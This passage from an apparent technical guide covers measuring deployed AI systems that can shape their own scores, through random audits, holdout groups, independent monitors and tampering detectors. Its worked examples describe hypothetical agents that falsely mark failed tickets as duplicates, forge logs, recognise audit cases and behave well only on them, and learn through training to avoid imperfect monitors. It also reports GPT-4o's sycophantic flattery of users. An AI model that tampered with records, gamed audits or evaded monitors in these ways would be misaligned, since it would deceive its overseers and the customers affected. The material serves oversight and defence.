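| On ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would think the two chatbots equally good. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, so the gap may be a different size in real shops.

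#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that led it to flatter real users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. One of the update's several changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals.

Before launch, OpenAI's own tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch. The rollout finished on April 25. OpenAI began to reverse it on April 28 and later called the launch the wrong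 decision.

The A/B test gave OpenAI a misleading result even though it compared two versions of the model. Thumbs-up ratings were one of the measures OpenAI used in such tests, and they had also helped train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on them. Randomly assigning users to a system can't correct this bias, because the ratings still come from people the system has flattered.

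The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when A/B results are good.

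#### Replacing the users with a model

A similar problem can arise when another model does the rating, which a company might prefer because a model doesn't tire or take offence. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe that writes up a doctor's visit and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judging model's criteria don't cover follow-up advice, the note can still pass. A team that keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest may then make such omissions more common.

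A team that uses an AI judge's scores to choose what to deploy needs other evidence that the choice was right. The paper cites a study in which eight judge designs detected a missing fact little better than chance. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points as measured by the original judge, but by 13.1 points as measured by a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

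### Where separate data can come from

Evaluators have four main ways to collect data that the system hasn't shaped, and most deployments need more than one.

| Source | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random group that the system doesn't serve | Missing labels and changed outcomes | Effects that spread to the comparison group |
| Outcomes from another team or instrument | Records that the system can influence | Outcomes that nobody measures |
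| Delayed follow-up | Ratings based on a first impression | People who can't be reached or never learn what happened |
| Raters who haven't dealt with the system | Flattery and personal persuasion | Claims that an outsider can't check either |

**A random comparison group** can show what would have happened without the system. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, tested an alert at UCLA's hospitals that discouraged doctors from repeating a diabetes test within 30 days. The alert uses a simple rule rather than AI, but the same design would suit an AI system. When a doctor began such an order, software silently and randomly assigned the patient to the alert group or a comparison group. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the alert group (10%) and 104 for the 161 patients in the comparison group (65%).

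Doctors left 90% of the orders unsigned when the alert appeared and about 35% when it didn't, so the alert's effect was about 55 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the hospital might have credited the alert with stopping all 90%.

Existing data can't easily replace the random group. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that it isn't enough to use patients who received a risk score but no treatment, even though nothing seems to have changed their outcome. Doctors usually have a reason for not treating somebody, and that reason may also affect the patient's outcome.

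The evaluator should then measure outcomes in the same way for both groups, preferably with people or instruments unconnected to the system. For the booking assistant, the evaluator would check the airline's records to see whether a ticket exists. In the kidney care trial reported in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, doctors necessarily knew when they saw an alert, but the investigators didn't know which patients were in which group. Two reviewers also checked a random sample of the electronic data against patients' charts.

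Follow-up has to wait until the outcome is known, which for the readmission model means at least 30 days. It should also include people who decided not to act. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, they would never have known. A follow-up survey could also miss the error by the booking assistant that discouraged people from travelling, unless the survey included people who didn't book and told them about the error.

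Outside raters are not swayed by the system's persuasive manner, but they need evidence beyond the conversation, such as a booking tool's error message. If the system falsely says that a booking succeeded, a rater who reads only the conversation has no more reason to doubt it than the customer had. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend hiding from raters which version of the system produced each output and how the judging model scored it. Such hints can influence even experts. In a mammography study they cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

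### The costs and limits of withholding a system

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

Installing the software at UCLA and running the first trial took about 340 hours of staff time, which is modest for a large organisation, and later trials can reuse most of that work. Keeping the groups apart is harder. Of the 249 clinicians in the trial, 25 treated patients in both groups, and an alert for one patient may have changed what they ordered for another. Sarkisian and colleagues accepted this because it would rarely happen and would only make the alert look less effective. This spillover would matter more for a system that people consult all day and learn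 from.

People may also refuse to go without a system they like. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. But 30% to 50% of them said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

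The 47 newly recruited developers appeared to be 4% faster with AI, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the tasks that AI would have helped with most were the most likely to be missing from the data. This is another example of label selection, but here the users removed the cases. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to comply, and fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own.

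At least in medicine, ethical concerns limit the collection of separate data. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses withholding a model's risk scores for some patients so that developers can use those patients' data to update the model. These patients can still have any treatment, but their doctors decide without the score. If the scores are useful, some of these patients may be worse off. Without such a group, however, each update would use data from patients whose risk the previous version helped to reduce. The updated model may then underestimate the risk of similar patients, who could miss treatment they need.

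How the hospital chooses the group also matters:

- A random sample of patients gives the most representative data, but these patients haven't agreed to go without the score.
- Withholding the score from whole hospitals or regions lets doctors treat all their own patients alike, but makes care depend on where somebody lives.
- Volunteers can consent, but they tend to differ from other patients, and there may be too few of them.

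Chislett and colleagues add that consent doesn't justify every risk, so withholding a score may be wrong even when patients volunteer. Whether it is wrong depends on what patients would lose. UCLA's ethics board decided that the trial of the diabetes-test alert wasn't research on human subjects, and nobody told the patients or doctors about it. Running a trial this way is easier to accept for an alert about redundant tests than it would be for one that warns of a heart attack.

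If nobody can safely go without the system, the evaluator has to look for a comparison that already exists. Many hospitals offer a treatment only to patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff. Patients just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the treatment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The design normally assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which may be false if the model keeps learning from the patients it helps to treat. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the design to such models and tests it in simulations of heart-disease prediction. The design provides little evidence about the treatment's effect on patients far from the cutoff, including those at the highest risk.

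## Random ground-truth audits: what to sample, how many cases, and how to correct the score

Collecting separate data is expensive, so most organisations will keep computing their scores mainly from ordinary records. A random ground-truth audit tests those records. An auditor draws cases at random, finds out what really happened in each, and corrects the score using the differences between the truth and the pipeline's results. A few hundred cases are often enough, even for a pipeline that handles millions, as long as the auditor draws them from the right list.

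### From the intake list to a decision

That list is the audit frame. For the support agent, it should contain every ticket that arrived, taken from a log the agent can't edit. The 2,000 failures that the agent falsely marked as duplicates are on the intake list but not among the scored tickets. The table shows what an auditor could expect from 400 tickets drawn from each group.

| Source of the 400 tickets | Truly resolved | Disagreements with the agent's records | Estimated resolution rate |
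|---|---|---|---|
| The 8,000 scored tickets | About 350 | None | 87.5% |
| The 10,000 tickets at intake | About 280 | About 80 false duplicates | 70% (95% interval 65.5–74.5%) |

The interval comes from the standard formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share resolved and n is the number of audited tickets.

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, points out that financial auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales missing from a company's books, an auditor might sample shipping documents, because goods that left the warehouse appear there even if no one recorded the sale.

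The list that the sample is drawn from also needs checking. Election auditors work from a ballot manifest. IFES (2021), an international election-support organisation, describes this as a log that audit officials create to show where and how the ballots are stored. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, advise comparing the manifest's total with the election results and counting the ballots in the batches that the sample came from. For tickets, the auditor could compare the number of entries on the intake list with the number of messages on the mail server.

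Some tickets on the list will be real duplicates. The auditor should identify these without relying on the agent's label and draw replacements. The standard from Australia's auditing standards board, AUASB, also requires a replacement when an audit procedure doesn't apply to a selected item.

The agent must not be able to predict which cases will be sampled. One worked example in the PCAOB standard takes every twentieth item. That may be fine for invoices, but an agent that noticed the pattern could tamper only with the tickets that wouldn't be checked. A random number generator is no safer if the agent can read its seed, the number that determines the whole sequence. San Francisco's election staff used ten-sided dice in a pilot audit (Democracy Fund, 2020). If several people each roll some of the seed's digits, no single person controls the sample.

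The auditor should freeze the records and verdicts before drawing the sample, then check the sample promptly. Otherwise the agent, or an employee with a bonus at stake, could correct the chosen records before the auditor checks them.

The auditor might establish the truth by phoning the customer or checking whether a refund reached the customer's account. Rereading the agent's log isn't enough, because the agent may have changed it. Lindeman and Stark similarly warn that an election audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

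Some customers won't answer. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, a study of a business-analysis agent in live use, Ren and Ahn (2026) argue that missing outcomes can't count as successes, because users who fail silently leave first. Suppose the auditor reaches 360 of 400 customers and finds that 252 had their problem solved. The success rate for the whole sample would be 63% if the 40 missing cases were all failures and 73% if they were all successes. The PCAOB standard recommends much the same test, letting the auditor leave missing items if counting them as errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways to get evidence. The standard also tells the auditor to ask why the items are missing.

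Before the audit starts, the evaluator should decide how to respond to each possible result, such as by correcting the score, enlarging the sample or withdrawing the score. Signs of deliberate falsification need a separate response, because even one forged customer reply, which barely changes the estimate, shows that the agent has a way to forge replies. Under the PCAOB standard, fraud ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry than an error does.

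### How many cases it takes to catch tampering

Suppose the agent has tampered with a share f of the cases in the frame, and an auditor who examines a tampered case recognises it with probability s, the auditor's sensitivity. A randomly drawn case then exposes the tampering with probability sf and fails to expose it with probability 1 − sf. If the draws are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − sf)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one tampered case is therefore

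1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ

If the agent tampers with 1% of cases, 300 audits have a 95% chance of catching the tampering when the auditor recognises every tampered case. The chance falls to 78% if the auditor recognises only half of them. Solving for n gives the number of audits needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of cases tampered with | Auditor recognises all | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
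| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For small rates, 3/(sf) is a good approximation. The size of the frame hardly matters, so 300 audits are about as informative for ten million cases as for 10,000.

A larger sample can't fix a bad sampling frame. None of the 8,000 scored tickets has a false label, so f is zero and auditing them can't detect the manipulation at any n. On the intake list f is 20%, and a good auditor who checks ten tickets has an 89% chance of finding a false duplicate.

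Under this formula, an audit that finds no tampering only sets an upper limit on the tampering rate. If an auditor who catches every tampered case finds none in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%. If the auditor catches only half of tampered cases, the limit is about 2%.

### Correcting the reported score

Once an audit has found errors, the evaluator can use them to correct the score. Suppose a pipeline reports 90% on 10,000 cases, with none left out. In 400 random audits, the auditor finds 32 false passes, where the pipeline recorded a success that didn't happen, and no false failures. The pipeline overstates the rate by an estimated 32/400, or 8 points, so the corrected score is 82%. The general rule is

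corrected score = reported score − (false passes − false failures) / n

Let a be the share of audited cases that are false passes and b the share that are false failures. The standard error is √([a + b − (a − b)²]/n), which here is √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or 1.36 points. The margin of error is 1.96 times that, so the corrected score is 82% ± 2.7 points.

The auditor could instead ignore the pipeline and report the success rate among the 400 audited cases. If that rate were also 82%, its margin would be 3.8 points. Reducing the margin to 2.7 points would take about 800 audits, twice as many as with the pipeline, even though the pipeline is wrong 8% of the time.

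This calculation is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed for scientists with many machine predictions but few careful measurements (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). Their method averages the predictions over all cases and subtracts the average error in the measured cases, which they call the rectifier. Survey statisticians already used the same estimator for simple averages and called it the "difference estimator".

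The method makes no assumption about the quality of the predictions, so it still works when an agent has tampered with the verdicts. It assumes that the audited cases come from the same population as the rest, and that the verdicts don't depend on the audit. An agent that learned which cases were in the sample and corrected only their verdicts would break the second assumption.

The evaluator can also restore the tickets that the support agent left out, because any provisional verdict will do. If the evaluator marks each of the 2,000 supposed duplicates as a pass before drawing the audit sample, the reported score becomes 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. The auditor then finds about 80 false passes in 400 tickets, or 20%, and subtracting 20 points from the reported score gives the true rate of 70%. Marking the duplicates as fails would give the same estimate.

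Poor verdicts can make the corrected score less precise than the audits alone, though. If the 400 audits contained 32 false passes and 32 false failures, the errors would cancel and the score would stay at 90%. But its margin would be 3.9 points, compared with 2.9 from the audited cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the verdicts an adjustable weight λ (lambda):

estimate = λ × (average verdict) + audited average of (truth − λ × verdict)

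Setting λ to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 ignores the pipeline. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the verdicts are biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the audits alone.

#### Why a single calibration isn't enough

Evaluators who grade answers with a model often measure the model's error rates once and apply them to every later score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of correction. If the grader passes a share p of the answers, accepts correct answers with probability q₁ and rejects incorrect ones with probability q₀, the corrected score is (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 70%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

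A grader's error rates depend on what it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are especially fragile, because the calibration may fit one model better than another. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an analysis of web agents in which three model graders recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18–48% among the longest. Such graders would underestimate an agent that takes longer routes.

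Ameur and colleagues then compared the two approaches on a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. Even with exact error rates for the calibration data, the reused correction was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. Tampering strengthens the case for fresh audits, because error rates measured on honest work don't reflect how often the grader misses forged logs.

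Using a model as the grader also doesn't necessarily reduce human labeling. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge with the number needed to audit the answers directly at the same precision. Using the judge required fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and answering model, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many labels as a direct audit.

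### Checking some groups more heavily

An auditor who distrusts the duplicate label can use stratified sampling to check more of the tickets marked as duplicates. The auditor divides the frame into groups, draws at random within each one, and weights each group's result by its share of the frame.

Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the 7,000 tickets that the pipeline counted as resolved, 50 of the 1,000 it counted as unresolved, and 150 of the 2,000 it dropped. If all the tickets in the first group were really resolved and none in the other two were, a simple average gives 200 out of 400, or 50%. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 tickets gives the correct rate, 0.7 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% + 0.2 × 0% = 70%.

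Choi and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 questions, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 audits, the typical error was 4.56 points when they split the audits equally between the groups and 2.46 points when they split them in proportion to group size. Most answers fell into one or two groups, so the equal split put too many audits into the small ones. The best possible allocation, which also takes more cases from groups with mixed results, reduced the error only to 2.41 points and required knowing the answers in advance.

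An auditor can approximate that allocation by checking a small pilot sample first, but this is rarely worth much trouble. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, auditing every case with the same probability gave an estimate with only about 8% more variance than the ideal design did, and a pilot-based design with 20,000 cases did no better. The main reason to stratify an audit for tampering is to check a larger share of the cases in a suspicious group.

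The auditor can group cases by something the agent reports, such as its confidence, without having to trust the report. False reports can make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the auditor samples randomly within every group and uses the right weights.

### Auditors who make mistakes

The corrected score of 82% assumes that the auditor found every false pass in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 32 found imply about 64 in the sample. The overstatement is then 16 points rather than 8, the corrected score is 74%, and the margin of error doubles to 5.3 points.

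The evaluator also has to know that the sensitivity is one half. One way to estimate it is to plant cases whose true outcome is already known. If the auditor recognises 25 of 50 planted false passes, the uncertainty in that estimate widens the margin around 74% to about 6.9 points. Even an unlimited number of audits would leave a margin of about 4.4 points, because the uncertainty about the auditor would remain. Choi and colleagues describe the same limit in general terms and add that if nobody knows how reliable the auditors are, one label per case generally can't determine the true score.

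They also give a correction for auditors who sometimes reject real successes and sometimes accept failures. If auditors accept real successes with probability h₁ and failures with probability h₀, and mark a share r of all cases as successes, the true success rate is (r − h₀)/(h₁ − h₀). For example, auditors who accept every success and one failure in ten will mark 73% of cases as successes when the true rate is 70%.

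Planted cases probably make auditors seem more accurate than they are, because a colleague's invented forgery may be easier to spot than one that has already fooled the grader. A second auditor can help by independently checking some of the same cases, but two people who see the same incomplete evidence will make the same mistake.

Ren and Ahn give an example of incomplete evidence, though their evaluators were models rather than people. To save money, they first showed the evaluators only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. When the evaluators read 20 reports in full, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share of reports judged free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. Sampling more reports but showing only the same parts of each would not have revealed the contradictions.

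### Rare severe failures and when to stop

Random samples often miss rare events. Suppose customers reported a gas leak in five of 10,000 tickets, and the support agent closed all five. A sample of 300 tickets has only a 14% chance of including any of them, and all five together would lower the score by only 0.05 points.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. An auditor of the support agent could therefore read every ticket that mentions a gas leak, an injury or a fire. The auditor should search the customers' original messages for these words, since the agent may have miscategorized the tickets. This search will miss customers who describe the danger in other words, so the auditor should still take a random sample of the remaining tickets.

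A standard 95% interval allows for only one look at the data, so an auditor checking for ordinary failures can't reliably update it after each case and stop once it looks convincing. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The standard intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%. This method requires the agent to stay the same throughout the audit, so a new version of the agent needs a new audit.

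Election audits have a rule for when to stop sampling and what to do if the evidence is weak. In Lindeman and Stark's version, for a winner with a reported 60% of the vote, officials start with T = 1. They draw ballots at random, multiplying T by 1.18 for each vote for the reported winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. If T rises above 9.9, they accept the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand. If the reported result is wrong, there is at most about a 10% chance that officials will accept it without a full count.

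The same procedure could test a claim that an agent resolves more than half of its tickets. The closer the true share is to half, the more checks to expect. In an election, officials can expect to check 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. An evaluator on a fixed budget may run out of audits before settling a close result, and should then report that the claim remains unproven.

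### When changes ship on test scores alone

Product teams also use scores to decide which changes to release. Many first try a change on an offline test, which is much cheaper than an A/B test with real users. If past gains on the offline test have predicted real gains, a team may start releasing promising changes without an A/B test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that skipping A/B tests removes the data the team would need to notice when the offline test stops predicting real gains.

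Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, also uses a support agent as his example. The offline test judges whether replies resolve a sample of tickets. The real outcome is whether customers' problems are resolved without a handover to a human or another contact within seven days. From 200 earlier changes, the team estimates how gains on the test relate to real gains. It then chooses a rule that limits the risk of releasing a change that doesn't help to 10%:

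- Release the change if it gains at least 2.9 points on the test.
- Drop it if it loses at least 3.0 points.
- Run an A/B test if it falls in between.

From then on, the team sees real outcomes only for changes between −3.0 and +2.9 points. Schultzberg proves that the team can't detect a breakdown among the released changes from these data. Suppose the rule works in one world, and a second world differs only above the release threshold, where a share r of the changes harm users. The team sees only the offline scores and the real outcomes below the threshold, which are the same in both worlds. Any statistical test therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, whether r is 0% or 100%.

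Unlike in the label selection described in the previous section, the offline score alone decides which changes get an A/B test. The team can therefore still estimate the relationship from the tested changes and extend it to the released ones, but it can't check whether the extension is right. The risk is greatest for changes that exploit a weakness in the offline test, because they can gain many points without helping anyone.

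Schultzberg simulated a breakdown of this kind. After a certain date, true test gains above 2 points brought smaller and smaller real benefits. The team considered 150 changes in each period and released about 19. Of those, 31% (about six per period) failed to help users, although the rule was meant to limit this share to 10%. Because test scores are noisy, some of the affected changes fell into the range that still got A/B tests. Even so, a monitor that used those tests detected the breakdown in only 1.7% of simulations.

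His remedy is to audit a fixed share q of the changes that the rule would release, chosen at random. The team runs an A/B test on them while the release goes ahead, which uses some user traffic but causes no delay. Because the choice is random, the audited changes represent all the released ones. In his example, the audited changes should improve the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, compared with 0.05 for all the changes under consideration.

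One audited change proves little, because its measured effect typically differs from the prediction by about 0.37 points. The team therefore calculates a standardised error for each one,

z = (measured effect − predicted effect) / √(v + σ²)

where v is the variance of real effects around their predictions and σ² is the variance of the A/B test's measurement error. If the rule still works, these values follow a standard normal distribution. Repeated negative values suggest that gains on the test no longer bring the expected benefits. To combine them, Schultzberg uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the team can check after every audit without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above a chosen limit.

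With q at 40%, or about eight audits per period, this method detected the breakdown in 96% of simulations, typically after 3.5 periods. The team then went back to A/B testing every change, and harmful releases after the breakdown fell from 59 per simulation to 23. When the team instead used the audit results to update the release rule, there were 31, because after the breakdown even a change with the best offline score had a 21% chance of not helping.

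Schultzberg set the false-alarm limit at 5%, but the guarantee assumes that the team knows exactly how test gains relate to real gains. In the simulations the team had to estimate this relationship, so he treats the limit as a rule of thumb. The actual false-alarm rate before the breakdown was 2.5%. A smaller q would also work, but more slowly, and he doesn't say which value is best. A team that releases few changes would need a high q to learn anything in time.

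These results come from simulations, and real relationships may be too weak to support such a rule. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, using a model's ratings of how informative each headline was as the offline test. The ratings predicted clicks so poorly that every headline would have needed an A/B test under the rule.

### Audits that the system can recognise

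An audit is representative only if the system treats the audited cases like any others. If the support agent can tell which tickets an auditor will check, it can handle those honestly and tamper with the rest. Suppose it recognises a share k of the tickets it would otherwise have tampered with and leaves them alone. The chance of catching it falls to

1 − (1 − sf(1 − k))ⁿ

With 1% tampering, a perfect auditor and 300 audits, a k of 90% lowers that chance from 95% to 26%. The corrected score is also too high, because the auditor finds too few false passes and subtracts too little.

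The best protection is to choose the audit cases after the agent has finished them and the pipeline has finalized its verdicts, so that the agent can't know which cases to handle carefully. The agent could still behave well only during an announced audit week, so auditors should draw the sample from the whole period that the score covers.

Some audits have to mark cases before the agent sees them, such as planted tickets from pretend customers or software changes already in an A/B test. The agent might recognise these from a test account, an experiment label in its logs, or a message tidier than most customers write. The evaluator can remove such clues, base planted tickets on real ones, and compare the agent's failure rate on them with its rate on similar real tickets audited afterwards. If the agent fails 2% of the planted tickets and 10% of the real ones, the planted ones are probably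 either too easy or too easy to recognise.

Feedback can also reveal the sampling pattern. If auditors concentrate on tickets where the agent reports low confidence, and its developers train it on the audit results, the agent may learn to report high confidence on its failures. With inverse-probability weighting, the auditor's estimate is still unbiased, but it is noisy if some groups are rarely checked. Ameur and colleagues limit the noise by setting a minimum chance of selection for every case.

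## Independent monitoring: redundant measurements, run records and outside reviewers

A random audit examines a few hundred cases closely, usually after the system has finished them. A monitor checks each case less closely but can cover every run or every ticket while the work goes on. A monitor is independent if the evaluated system can neither write nor select the monitor's records and verdicts. Otherwise, the system could tamper with the monitor too.

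### What makes a monitor independent

Suppose the company with the support agent builds a program that reads the agent's notes on each ticket and flags anything that looks wrong. The program would probably miss the 2,000 false duplicates, because its only evidence is the agent's own account. It needs a separate source of data, such as the mail server's record of which customers wrote again within a week.

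Independent monitoring also needs separate write access. The mail server's record doesn't help if the monitor reads it from a spreadsheet that the agent updates, or if the agent can switch off the program that copies it. The monitor's output needs the same protection, because an agent that can close alarms doesn't need to avoid triggering them.

Incentives can bias human monitors. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the resolution rate has little reason to question a duplicate. A model used as a monitor may instead make the same mistakes as the system it checks if both come from the same model family. In the clinical example from the section on separate data, a judge from a different family measured only about half the improvement that the original judge had.

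Finally, the monitor's verdict should not count towards the score it checks. Suppose the company subtracts a point for every alarm and trains the agent on the result. The agent can then gain points either by marking fewer false duplicates or by marking only those the monitor doesn't recognise, and the score doesn't show which it did. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses this kind of arrangement, in which an agent earns reward for finishing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. According to the paper, if violations still bring more reward on average after the penalties, further training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. The argument is theoretical, but it needs few assumptions.

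An evaluator can still reject a run because a monitor found cheating. METR did this in one of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating runs as failures. The monitor stays useful as long as nobody trains the model on its findings or keeps picking the version it flags least often. Publishing the raw score alongside the monitor's findings is safest, because readers can then see how much the findings change the score.

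### Learning from measurements that disagree

Measuring the same outcome several times is one way to get separate data. If two cameras watch a vault and somebody tampers with only one, the footage won't match. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) asked whether such mismatches could also help find cases where the tampering succeeded completely and every measurement agrees.

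They built four text datasets in which each case has a description of what happened, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. The cases in the trusted set are simple enough that the measurements always match the true outcome, but measurements in the untrusted set can be wrong. When all the measurements for an untrusted case indicate success, the success may be real or fake, and the detector has to tell which without having seen any true labels from the untrusted set.

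In the simplest dataset, each case is a short computer program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that contains a diamond. The program prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other lines of the program falsify the shine and the description.

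The main technique has three steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements from the description. To do this well, the model probably has to work out what happened to the diamond.
2. Fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal representation of each case. The probe learns to separate trusted cases, where the measurements agree, from untrusted cases where they disagree.
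3. Apply the probe to the untrusted cases where every measurement reports success. Those that resemble the inconsistent cases are more likely to be fake.

This works because a clumsy attempt to tamper may falsify one measurement and miss another, whereas an honest but clumsy attempt at the job should show failure on all of them. Cases where the measurements disagree therefore serve as examples of tampering without anyone having to label them.

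Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table also gives a similar score for how well the underlying model predicted the individual measurements.

| Dataset | Measurements | Prediction of the measurements | Detection of fake successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three printed properties of the vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
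| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | 0.92 | Learning from inconsistency worked best |
| Properties of a rewritten text | Three features of the text | 0.84 | Learning from inconsistency beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Correctness of a program | Five to ten test results | 0.77 | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

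The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true labels. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to this ceiling on the first two datasets, so the ranking of the techniques is more reliable than their distance from it.

Detection worked better where the model could predict the measurements well, which makes sense because a model that can't predict a test result probably hasn't worked out what the program does. But Roger and colleagues point out that in the last two datasets, an honest programmer's mistake also makes some tests fail and others pass, so disagreement between tests there isn't a sign of tampering. The owner of a real system should first check how often honest work produces this kind of disagreement. If honestly handled support tickets often show both a refund at the bank and an angry second message from the customer, that mismatch is weak evidence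 that the agent tampered with anything.

Detectors trained only on trusted data can do worse than chance. On the stories, some of them tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The trusted stories were short and simple, and the detectors had apparently learned features that indicated the opposite in more complicated stories.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The detectors used models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so no system was trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues expected that a system trained to leave no evidence might produce many complete fakes and very few inconsistent cases, leaving the detector little to learn from. This is another reason to keep a monitor's verdict out of the score.

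### Why three sensors can count as one

Agreement between measurements is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. In the vault programs, all three measurements read the same vault object, and one action in the dataset replaces the whole vault with an imitation, which could falsify all three at once. In the profit stories, the auditor's phone call to the bank does not go through the website, so forging the website would not be enough to falsify both measurements.

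A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let c be the chance that one shared weakness makes all k sensors report a false success, and let r be the chance that each sensor is fooled separately when the shared weakness plays no part. The chance that all of them are wrong together is

c + (1 − c) × rᵏ

Suppose each sensor is fooled 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, three sensors are all fooled at once in only 0.1% of cases. Now suppose half of each sensor's errors come from a shared weakness. That weakness fools every sensor 5% of the time, and each sensor is separately fooled in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. All three are then fooled in 5.01% of cases, about fifty times as often as with independent errors. Even with ten sensors, all of them are fooled about 5% of the time.

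The support agent's owner might see a ticket shown as resolved in the ticket system's status field, a daily summary and a dashboard chart. If the agent sets the status field and the other two copy it, the owner has only one measurement. A refund record from the bank and a phone call to the customer would be better evidence than any number of additional charts that copy the same field.

To find shared weaknesses, the owner can trace each measurement back to its source, as in the map of routes, and look for points that several measurements pass through. These are often a login, a database, a clock or a supplier. The bank record and the phone call also share a weakness if both use contact details that the agent can edit.

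### What a run record adds to a transcript

A record of the run can show tampering directly, whereas redundant measurements reveal it indirectly, through results that don't fit together. BenchShield, whose static check finds open routes before a run, has a second part that monitors the run. The test software records when protected material becomes visible to the agent, when the agent changes something, and what the agent submits. It also records which inputs the grader received, where the score came from, and what the software released afterwards.

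A program compares these events with the rules for the task. Reviewing models handle questions of meaning, such as whether a submitted file meets the task's requirements, and each model sees only the evidence for its own question. Their answers can flag a run but can't change the recorded events.

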